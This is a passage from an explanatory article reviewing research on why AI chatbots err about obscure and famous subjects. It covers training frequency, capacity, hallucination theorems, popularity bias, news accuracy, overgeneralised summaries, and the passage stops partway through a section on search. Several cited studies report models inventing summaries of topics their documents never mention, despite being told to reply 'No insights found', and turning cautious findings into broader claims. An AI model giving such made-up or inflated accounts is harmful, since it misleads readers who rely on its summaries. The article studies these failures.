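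Badhe and colleagues' survey of rare knowledge explains why repetition would matter. Training adjusts a model's parameters, and a fact's expected share of those adjustments is proportional to how often it appears. A rare fact therefore produces few adjustments, and later text on other subjects can undo them. Badhe and colleagues call this "gradient dilution". Training also rewards good guesses. If a model has read little about a particular person from 18th-century France, it can often predict text about them fairly well by treating them as a typical peasant.

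The pattern persists in recent models. *KoAGE* (2026) tested how well models knew newly coined Korean words. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71% on words that experts first recorded in 2020 and 41% on those from 2024, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 59% to 28%. Some of the newest words may have appeared after a model's cutoff, so a separate analysis of five models included only words from before the cutoff. In that analysis, accuracy rose with the number of times a word was mentioned. Among words with similar numbers of mentions, it also rose by 3.5 points for each year of a word's age. The mentions were counted in a public collection of text, not the models' own training data, so older words may have scored higher partly because they had more mentions that the researchers couldn't count.

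How often a fact appears only partly determines whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) followed small models through training and found that they sometimes forgot facts with more than 1,000 mentions and learned facts with fewer than ten. The form of the text also matters. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models learned invented facts better from varied documents than from plain structured lists, although the lists stated the facts more directly. A river that appears in travel guides, news reports and histories may therefore be easier to learn about than one that appears equally often in near-identical database pages.

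A model can also use a subject's fame to answer correctly without the relevant knowledge. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between a country's area and the number of times it appears in one model's training text, with both on logarithmic scales. A model could therefore do fairly well at saying which of two countries is larger by picking the one that appeared more often in its training text.

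### Limited storage

Researchers measure a model's capacity in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one birthday from 365 possible dates takes about 8.5 bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer, and calculated how many bits the models had learned. The models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one when each appeared 100 times.

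At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. That would seem to leave room for facts about the Pequonnock River, but their training text contained only facts to learn, while most web text is of little use for learning facts. When they mixed in seven parts of "junk" text for every part of useful text, the models' capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell to a twentieth of its junk-free level. More repetition made up for most of the loss, bringing capacity to a third of that level with 300 exposures and about three quarters with 1,000.

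Measured capacity is not always two bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter using random data, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for a different kind of model and task. In these studies, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but we can't use the results to calculate how many rivers a particular chatbot knows.

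There may also be no fixed number of exposures that is enough for a model to learn a fact. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied their share. A model with 410 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographical details when biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies at a share of 20%, even after training on each one about 3,000 times.

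Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. A model has limited capacity, and training fills it with whatever most improves predictions for the space it takes up. If a biography rarely comes up, the model gains more by using that space for general patterns in web text, and training for longer without raising the biographies' share of the text doesn't change this. Randomly leaving out some of the biographies helped the models memorise more of them in total, because each remaining one appeared more often. Niche topics make up far less than 20% of real training text, but real models are also far larger, so the experiment supports the idea of a threshold without showing where it lies for a chatbot.

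*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. On average, models with ten times as many parameters scored about 16 percentage points higher, but the gain varied greatly between tiers.

| Tier | Points gained with ten times the parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 (best known) | 7 |
| 2 | 14 |
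| 3 | 28 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2 |

Model size made little difference on the easiest questions, which nearly all the models could answer, or on the hardest, which nearly all of them missed. This pattern is partly a result of the test's design. Li sorted the questions into tiers by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, so larger models were bound to do better on the middle tiers.

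A comparison across release dates is less open to that objection. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores for models of the same size rose by only about 0.13 points per month, which could easily be due to chance. If factual knowledge had improved as quickly as general ability, the gain would have been about 1.3 points per month. A small model released this year may reason much better than an old one of the same size and still know no more about obscure subjects. This helps explain why GPT-5 did so much better on little-known rivers than the two small models in the same test.

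### Stored facts that a model can't recall

A shortage of space alone doesn't explain one of Li's results. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5% of the questions in the sixth tier when it replied directly, but 46.4% when it first wrote out its reasoning. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so it had probably stored many of the facts it failed to give when it replied directly.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* separates storing a fact from recalling it. To test storage, the researchers gave each model a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it, either by continuing the passage or by answering a question placed at the end. To test recall, they asked for the same fact in ordinary questions, without the passage. The paper reported that frontier models had stored nearly all the facts in its test.

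| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

The gap between popular and less popular facts is five points in storage and 21 in recall. Reasoning before answering raised recall by 20 points for less popular facts and 11 for popular ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* therefore disputes the usual explanation that large models fail on rare facts because they never learned them.

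That conclusion holds for facts in Wikipedia, which developers probably include in their training data, perhaps more than once. It may not hold for facts about a disorder that appears in only two case reports. The researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess, but the test could still count some good guesses as stored facts, because a hundred words of context narrow down the possible answers.

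The result makes an earlier forecast look too pessimistic. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with few relevant documents. Li roughly estimates that GPT-5 has 2 trillion (2 × 10¹²) parameters, and it had stored at least 95% of the Wikipedia facts. The tests differ, so this result doesn't directly refute the forecast.

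Smith and colleagues suggest that a stored fact can be hard to recall because other facts interfere with it. Each fact can be pictured as a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model has more facts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and recalling one fact also brings up faint traces of others. Repetition strengthens the fact's own signal, while a larger model has more dimensions and so less overlap. This would explain why model size and a fact's popularity can partly substitute for each other. They say that their data are consistent with this account but don't rule out others.

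Badhe and colleagues' survey lists further possible causes. Models read rare names as several short tokens, which may make the names harder to learn than common words that form a single token. Training in conversation can lead a model to hedge or decline to answer when a subject is obscure. The software that picks each token often discards the least likely ones, which may include the right answer about a rare subject. This last cause probably explains few errors, because if the right answer had only a 2% chance, the model would be wrong 98% of the time even if the software discarded nothing.

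### Facts seen once

These experiments don't predict how many errors a model should make, but Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that, under certain conditions, there is a minimum. In 2025, Kalai, two of his colleagues at OpenAI, and Vempala extended the result to cover questions and "I don't know" answers.

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from a pattern. The proof builds on a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist records 100 butterflies, and 12 of them belong to species recorded only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next butterfly has a 12% chance of belonging to a new species. If many species have turned up only once, many more probably haven't turned up at all.

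Now replace the butterflies with *N* statements of people's birthdays in a model's training text. Let *s* be the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by *N*. This is a share of the statements, not of the people. By the same reasoning, *s* estimates how often a new question will be about someone whose birthday never appeared. The model can only guess at those birthdays, and it will nearly always be wrong. The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

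error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday), and ln is the natural logarithm. The term with *N* allows for chance variation in the sample. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. A calibrated model's probabilities match reality, just as it rains on about 30% of the days for which a good forecaster gives a 30% chance. δ covers all the answers to which the model gives a probability above a threshold (1 in 364 for birthdays). It is the difference between how often the model produces such answers and how often they occur in the kind of text it was trained on.

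Suppose *s* is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, so δ is zero. The table shows how much the guarantee depends on the amount of data.

| Birthday statements (*N*) | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | None (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |

With enough data, the minimum error rate approaches *s*. It can't be much higher than *s*, because the 2025 paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above *s*. With 100 million statements, that method's error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

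The theorem's unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. The facts it saw once are used only to estimate how many such people there are. The theorem does not imply that models get those facts wrong, and the minimum would still apply to a model that had memorised all of them.

The theorem also helps explain the difference between popular and niche subjects. Almost every head of state's birthday appears many times in the training text, so *s* is close to zero for these birthdays. It may be very high for the birthdays of people who appear only in a local obituary. A model trained the same way on both groups should then make few errors about the first and many about the second.

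The numbers shouldn't be taken too literally, because they depend on several assumptions. Each correct answer must be random and independent of the others, with only one way to write it. The training text must be free of errors, and users must ask about people in the same proportions as the text covers them. The first and last conditions rarely hold exactly. The researchers note that real training text contains mistakes, which may push the error rate higher. The statements in the text must also be drawn independently. If a website copied every obituary, each birthday would appear at least twice and *s* would fall to zero, even though the model would have learned about no additional people.

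Experiments support the general relationship more than the exact formula. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that attempts to turn the 2023 version into an equation gave coefficients that varied greatly with the model and the data. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the 2023 version guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about how probabilities are spread over the facts.

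The theorem also doesn't prove that chatbots must hallucinate. It applies most naturally to a base model, which has only been through pre-training. Ordinary pre-training tends to make δ small, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated at that stage but less so after further training. Suppose a model in the example above replied "I don't know" to every question about an unseen birthday, although its training text would have given a date. Its δ would be about 20%, which cancels *s*, and the minimum error rate would be zero. The 2025 paper makes the same point with a simple system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to all others. The researchers say chatbots don't abstain more often because tests reward guessing.

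The minimum also assumes that the model can use only its training text. A search can supply a birthday missing from that text, so the minimum doesn't apply to a system that finds and uses the right page.

### Independent accounts and copies

Some training documents contain mistakes. Well-known subjects may have an advantage here because they have more correct documents to offset each mistake.

Suppose 100 documents give the length of a river. Forty give the correct figure of 16 km, and the other 60 each give a different wrong figure. A model that reproduces these frequencies will assign 16 km a probability of 40% and each wrong figure 1%, so software that picks the most probable answer will choose the right one. If the 60 wrong documents had all copied the same misprint, that figure would have a probability of 60%, and the software would choose it instead.

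Independent accounts are therefore much more useful than copies. Suppose 25 web pages cover a subject, and each original account has a 20% chance of being wrong on some point. The table shows the chance that most of the pages are wrong, depending on how many share the same original account.

| Pages carrying the same account | Pages with independent accounts | Chance that most pages are wrong |
|---|---|---|
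| 0 | 25 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.6% |
| 11 | 14 | 16% |
| 13 | 12 | 20% |
| 25 | 0 | 20% |

If 13 or more of 25 pages carry the same account, the majority is right only if that account is right, so the 25 pages together are no more reliable than one. If a thousand websites repeated Wikipedia's figure of 156 miles for the Chicago River, the figure would be no more accurate, but a model would be more likely to learn it.

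*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) comes closest to testing this in a language model. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced those frequencies would assign 50% probability to the correct solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned it 59%. When the errors all followed the same false rule, the figure was 49%, so the model did not favor the correct solution.

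Making the false rule more common than the truth had a large effect. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. This supports the part of the argument about copies.

The evidence that independent accounts help is weaker. In the same set of problems, models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth even when the errors were random. Models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on a similar set, gave the correct solution about 55% to 57% of the time. Correct solutions to mathematical problems also follow rules that a model can learn, but there are no such rules for calculating a river's length from its course. None of these experiments tests whether independent accounts of ordinary facts make a large chatbot more accurate, so that claim is still an inference from the arithmetic.

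Popular subjects may also be easier to summarize because writers have already selected and ordered the most important facts about them in encyclopedia entries, textbook chapters and obituaries. A model asked about the Yangtze can follow many such accounts. For a rare disorder, it may have seen only case reports, each about one patient, with no overview of which symptoms are typical. This seems likely to affect what a summary includes as well as whether its claims are true, but it is also an inference. Researchers could test it by comparing summaries of subjects that appear equally often in the training text, half with an existing overview and half without.

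## When do AIs get well-known subjects wrong?

Models still make many errors about famous subjects, especially when the question is about a minor detail, a better-known answer competes with the right one, the facts have changed recently, or people often repeat a falsehood. In a 2025 test, a small model made errors about half as often for the most popular people as for the least popular. But 29% of its errors about popular people drew on something it had learned about the person, compared with 1% for obscure people. Such errors tend to be plausible, so readers may find them harder to catch.

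### Errors that draw on real associations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's false answers into two kinds. One kind, the *unassociated hallucination*, depends little on what the model has learned about the subject. For example, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", a reasonable guess for almost any American.

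An *associated hallucination* comes from a strong link the model has learned between the subject and something else. A model asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" might write "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but he taught law and began his political career in Chicago, so the two names often appear together. People make the same kind of mistake. Cheang and colleagues give "Chicago" as the correct ending for "Barack Obama studied in the city of", but he went to college in Los Angeles and New York and to law school in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

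The researchers tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on 12,293 incomplete sentences about people. Completing each sentence required the person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To classify a wrong answer, they ran the model again while blocking information from the person's name from reaching the point where the model predicts the answer, and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, they counted the error as associated.

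The table gives the results for Llama 3, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. Mistral's results were similar.

| Llama 3 8B | Least popular people | Most popular people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucinations | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 94% | 34% |
| Associated share of all errors | 1% | 29% |

Of every 100 answers about the most popular people, 48 were wrong. Even in this group, most of the errors (34 of 48) were unassociated.

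The 29% depends on the researchers' cutoff, which was the average reliance on the name among correct answers. Some correct answers must fall below that average, and an error that relied on the name just as much as they did would count as unassociated, so the share could be too low. The method also measures how much the name mattered without checking whether the wrong answer had any real connection with the person. Finally, the study tested small models. A larger one would know more parents and birthdays, so it would make fewer errors, but the study can't show what share of them would be associated.

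Associated errors are also hard to detect from inside the model. The probability Llama 3 gave to its answer was no better than chance at separating associated errors from correct answers, though it worked well for unassociated errors.

### Obscure details of famous subjects

Llama 3 gave the right parent, spouse or birth date for the most popular people only about half the time. Few documents may mention a famous person's mother, and Kandpal and colleagues found that documents mentioning both the person and the answer matter most for accuracy.

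Suppose 50,000 documents mention a famous physicist, 20,000 of them name her husband, and 20 name her mother. A model is more likely to get her mother's name wrong than her husband's, although the physicist's page views are the same for both questions. The question about her mother may even be riskier than the same question about an unknown person, because the model has learned the names of the physicist's husband, sister and daughter and could give one of those instead.

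A short general summary mostly avoids this problem, because the model is most likely to include the facts that appear most often in its training text. The risk grows as the reader asks for more detail. A reader might get a good overview of the Yangtze and then ask who first surveyed one of its upper gorges, which is a niche question even though the river is famous.

### When the right answer is the less famous one

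A model may prefer whichever possible answer it has learned more about. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. In one example, the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the correct answer was Marie de' Medici. Both women married Henry IV of France, but Marguerite's Wikipedia article gets more views.

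The researchers took 12,210 questions from four existing tests and had GPT-4o suggest 20 wrong answers to each. They measured the popularity of every answer by its Wikipedia page views, then made six versions of each question. Five of these changed only the three wrong options. The wrong options were all more popular than the correct answer in the "popular trap", all less popular in the reverse version, and chosen at random in a baseline version.

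They tested 22 open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on all the questions, and several stronger models on the 874 questions from one of the four tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Wrong options | Average of 22 open models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 65.1% | 62.8% |
| All more popular than the answer | 43.8% | 58.7% | 55.4% |
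| All less popular than the answer | 43.3% | 67.3% | 64.6% |

When the wrong options were all more popular than the correct one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.4 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 7.4, and OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before answering, lost 5.6. The 22 open models lost nothing on average, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title.

Abdallah and colleagues rely mainly on other measures. They report a correlation of about −0.88 between the popularity of the option a model chose and whether it was correct. This strong correlation is largely a result of the test's design, because every wrong option in the popular trap is more popular than the right one, so even a random mistake means choosing a more popular answer. They also report that in 29% of the cases where a model fell into the trap, it answered correctly in the reverse version. But average accuracy was almost the same in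 both versions, so about as many answers must have changed from right to wrong.

Their explanation for the flat averages is that a very famous wrong option may have little to do with the question, which makes it easy to rule out. That could hide a real preference for famous names. The models showed some sign of one in the version where the correct answer was "None of the above" and the wrong options were one very popular name and two obscure ones. They chose the popular name 34% of the time and the correct answer 11%. The two obscure names shared the other 55%, about 27% each, so the famous name had a modest advantage over each.

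The evidence suggests that three fairly strong models have a moderate tendency to choose the more familiar name, and that smaller models have a weak one. This tendency can help, since the better-known candidate is often the right one. It would make a model less accurate when the right answer is the less famous person, as with a discovery that people usually credit to a more famous colleague. Multiple-choice questions can't show how often this happens in a summary, where the model has no list of names to choose from.

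### Current news

News events can be among the best-covered subjects in the world but too recent to be in a model's training data, so a chatbot has to search for them. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), 10% of people in a Reuters Institute survey used chatbots for news.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search over 14 days in February 2026. Each day the researchers collected stories from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to write 2,100 five-option questions about details in the stories, such as which city hosted a round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia.

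Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash's 0.6-point lead means little because it wrote the questions. The high scores show that a chatbot with a good search tool can usually find a specific fact within a day of publication, at least when the source is as easy to find as the BBC.

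The scores would be lower in ordinary use, where questions don't come with answer options. In a one-day trial, removing the options lowered accuracy by 16% to 17% on average. The options evidently provided strong clues. Without web search, chatbots still chose the right one 51% to 61% of the time, even though the events had happened after their training and random guessing would score 20%.

More than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbots found the wrong source or no relevant one. When they had a correct source, they nearly always answered correctly. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often gave different details from the Hindi story. A chatbot can therefore get an event wrong even if it is well known in one language, because the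 chatbot relies on sources in another language that cover it poorly.

A small mistake in the question lowered scores more than the choice of language did. When the researchers made a detail in the question false, models that had scored 88% to 96% dropped to between 19% and 70%. The most susceptible model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Someone who half remembers a news story could easily make such a mistake.

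*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries asked them 30 questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 complete answers for accuracy, sourcing and context. They also rated whether each answer separated opinion from fact and whether the assistant had added its own opinions.

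Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had a problem of some size. Significant sourcing problems, such as a missing link or a linked page that didn't support the claim, affected 31%. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%, and a serious lack of context affected 14%. These figures overlap because one answer could have several problems.

Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. All four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. Gemini's poor overall result was therefore due more to its sourcing than to its accuracy.

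These results look much worse than those of Suzgun and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. A multiple-choice question tests one fact, while a full answer contains many. If each claim had a 95% chance of being right, and errors were independent, 40% of answers with ten claims would contain at least one error. The 2026 study also tested newer models.

The EBU study's design may have raised the number of problems it found. Each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users ask for this, and it may have led chatbots to credit a broadcaster with claims it hadn't made. The journalists were also judging how the chatbots treated their own employers' work.

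The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's results with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The first round had used paid versions of some chatbots, so the real improvement may have been larger. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, after the companies had replaced the models tested.

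The type of question mattered a great deal, even though nearly all the subjects were famous. The table shows how often an answer had at least one significant problem other than sourcing.

| Question | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
| Why did the US bomb Yemen? | 46% |
| Is Türkiye in the EU? | 18% |
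| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
| How many countries will the 2026 World Cup be played in? | 9% |

The easier questions have short answers that rarely change. The death toll from the March 2025 earthquake, by contrast, rose for weeks, so a search could return several figures, each correct when it was published. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, noticed that chatbots often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account.

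AIs can also give outdated answers about well-known subjects because old coverage outweighs new. Pope Francis died in April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one broadcaster an answer naming Francis as the current pope. One such answer from Copilot also included the date of his death. Twelve years of text naming Francis as pope may have outweighed the search results. The same imbalance affects any well-known position soon after it changes hands. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left office.

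### Widely repeated misconceptions

A model repeats a misconception because many people have written it in the training text, whereas in an associated hallucination it confuses related facts, such as a birthplace and a workplace. Krestnikov's small models preferred a false solution once it was more common than the true one. A subject's fame doesn't prevent such errors, and may make things worse by giving people more occasions to repeat the mistake.

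The most famous misconceptions may be less dangerous than this suggests, because they attract corrections. Many accounts of Napoleon's height mention the myth that he was unusually short and explain that he was about average for his time. A model trained on them can learn the correction along with the myth. Chatbots can also correct recent falsehoods. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia.

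The greater risk probably comes from errors that people repeat but seldom discuss, such as a wrong date or measurement that one website copies from another. For example, few people would write an article to correct the claim that the Chicago River is 156 miles long. A model's training data would therefore contain few corrections, and a reader who tried to check the claim might find only more copies of it.

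A chatbot can also dismiss a true story as a misconception. NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams went to the International Space Station in June 2024 for about eight days, but their spacecraft malfunctioned and they stayed for nine months. When the Finnish and Portuguese broadcasters asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it denied that they had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film.

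## Does giving the AI the sources make obscure subjects safe to summarise?

A model that works from a good document doesn't have to recall the facts, so the subject's obscurity matters much less. But models often state a study's findings more broadly than the study does, and some will summarise a topic that the document never mentions. Search is riskier than a supplied document because the system has to find the right pages first, and a rare subject may have few or none. In a 2024 test, search improved answers about obscure subjects but left many of them wrong. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of current chatbots.

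### Summaries of a supplied text

If someone uploads a survey of the Pequonnock River and asks for a summary, the model can copy the river's length from the survey instead of guessing. The model still needs general skills, such as telling a main point from an aside, but it learned those from texts on every kind of subject. The number of training documents about the Pequonnock should therefore matter much less. Kandpal and colleagues found that GPT-Neo models did better on rare facts when given the right paragraph.

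Obscure subjects can still cause errors if a document uses methods or terms that the model has rarely seen. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models on research papers about microbes that cause cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false or distorted statements in 75 answers each. The smaller GPT-5 Nano made seven because it misread the field's methods, and these errors affected its judgement of how strong the evidence was. The larger models did not do better on omissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash the least.

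Other recent results are also good. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 with specialists at summarising a consensus statement on rehabilitation after knee cartilage injuries. It found no significant differences, although a test on one consensus statement could easily miss a real difference.

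*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reviews the case that summarisation is a solved problem. Several studies have found that people prefer models' summaries to human ones, and that the models' summaries contain fewer hallucinations. Other evidence comes from tests judged by models, which can favour their own output. Readers' preferences are also weak evidence about obscure subjects, because a reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell what a summary has left out.

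### Findings that grow in the summary

A summary can get every number right and still claim more than the document does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for this problem. The models summarised 200 abstracts from science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

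The researchers compared the wording of the conclusions in the original and the summary. They called a conclusion "generalised" if it made a claim about a whole category without saying how many or which members, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. The table shows an example of each change.

| Change | Original | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| From the patients studied to a general claim | After hip or knee surgery, aspirin "resulted in a significantly higher rate" of blood clots than enoxaparin | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots |
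| From past to present | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
| From description to advice | The results support "the use of the Mediterranean diet" for heart patients | The diet "should be considered" |

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The next table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

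| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The study's highest figure, 73%, is the difference between Llama's 93 generalised summaries and the 20 original abstracts that were generalised. Claude 2, an older model, produced 19 generalised summaries, one fewer than the originals. Asking for accuracy made most models generalise more, and Peters and Chin-Yee can only speculate about why. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a "temperature" of zero than at 0.7. This setting controls how randomly the software picks each token.

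For the full articles, the researchers also had summaries by specialists from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries. The difference in the share of summaries with such a conclusion is smaller than that ratio suggests. If 30% of the specialists' summaries had one, for example, 68% of the models' summaries would, a little over twice as many.

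A broader claim can also be true. Peters and Chin-Yee measured summaries against the original wording and did not judge whether the evidence justified going further. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" may do no harm. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, states that chatbots "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, which is a broader claim than the study supports.

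But some of the changes could mislead a doctor or patient. One original reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two specific doses, improved blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option". Someone reading about a common treatment will probably find its limits elsewhere, but if the only study of a rare disorder followed a dozen patients for six months, a summary that omits those details may be all the reader sees.

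The models in this study date from early 2025 or before, but GPT-5, a newer model, has shown a related problem. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that it frequently overstated the strength of medical evidence. When asked whether surgery to fix the shoulder blade in place helps people with muscular dystrophy to use their arms, GPT-5 noted that there were no randomised trials, yet answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests a possible cause. It found that two leading models interpreted unquantified scientific claims differently from both scientists and the public, and may read such claims more broadly than the scientists intended.

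### Topics that the documents don't mention

People often ask about a topic without knowing whether the documents they supplied cover it. A patient might upload three papers on a rare disorder and ask for their findings on pregnancy. If the papers don't mention pregnancy, the model should reply that they don't.

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, tested this with sets of two to ten news articles or conversations. They asked five models to summarise what the documents said about a related topic that none of them covered, and told the models to write "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. The best of the five, Llama 3.1 70B, declined 71% of the time on news. The models declined less often as the number of documents grew.

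All five models are now old, but newer tests have found the same weakness in many others. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured how often 35 models made up answers to questions about things that did not exist in the supplied documents. It used the settings that gave each model its lowest rate. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, roughly the length of a short book, GLM 4.5 invented answers to only 1.2% of the questions, but 17 of the 35 models did so for more than a quarter. With 200,000 tokens, no model got below 10%. Larger models were not always safer, as the rate was 40% for the smallest Llama 3.1 model, 50% for the middle one and 27% for the largest.

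The choice of tool may also matter, though the evidence is thin. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), 12 of 40 answers about supplied documents contained a hallucination. Google's NotebookLM, which is designed to answer from a user's documents and cite them, hallucinated in 2 of 15 answers, compared with 6 of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini. If NotebookLM and ChatGPT were equally reliable, a gap at least as large as theirs would still occur by chance about one time in five.

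These results are a reason to be careful when asking narrow questions about obscure subjects. Documents about a well-known disease are likely to answer a question about pregnancy, for example, but three case reports on a rare disorder probably won't.

### When memory competes with the document

A summary depends on both the supplied text and what the model learned in training, and the two may conflict. Suppose a document about Argentina's Colorado River states that it rises in the Andes, but most of the model's training text about "the Colorado River" concerned the one that rises in the Rocky Mountains and flows through the Grand Canyon. The model will usually follow the document, because it is in the input. But if the document mentions the Andes only once, many pages before the end, the model may write the Rockies instead.

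*RPDR* (2026) describes models answering from memory and confusing rare facts with more popular ones they have learned. Something similar may have happened when chatbots kept naming Francis as pope after his death, even though they had search tools.

An obscure subject is partly protected here, because the model has no strong memory of the Pequonnock that could override a survey of it. The danger is probably greatest for obscure subjects that resemble famous ones, such as a rare disorder that shares most of its symptoms with a common disease. A document that corrects a widely repeated figure would also be at risk. How often this happens is unclear.

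### How search builds an answer, and where it fails

When the system searches for sources instead of using a text the user supplied, it has to choose them itself, and it can go wrong at several points before the model writes anything. Suppose a user asks for an account of Argentina's Colorado River.

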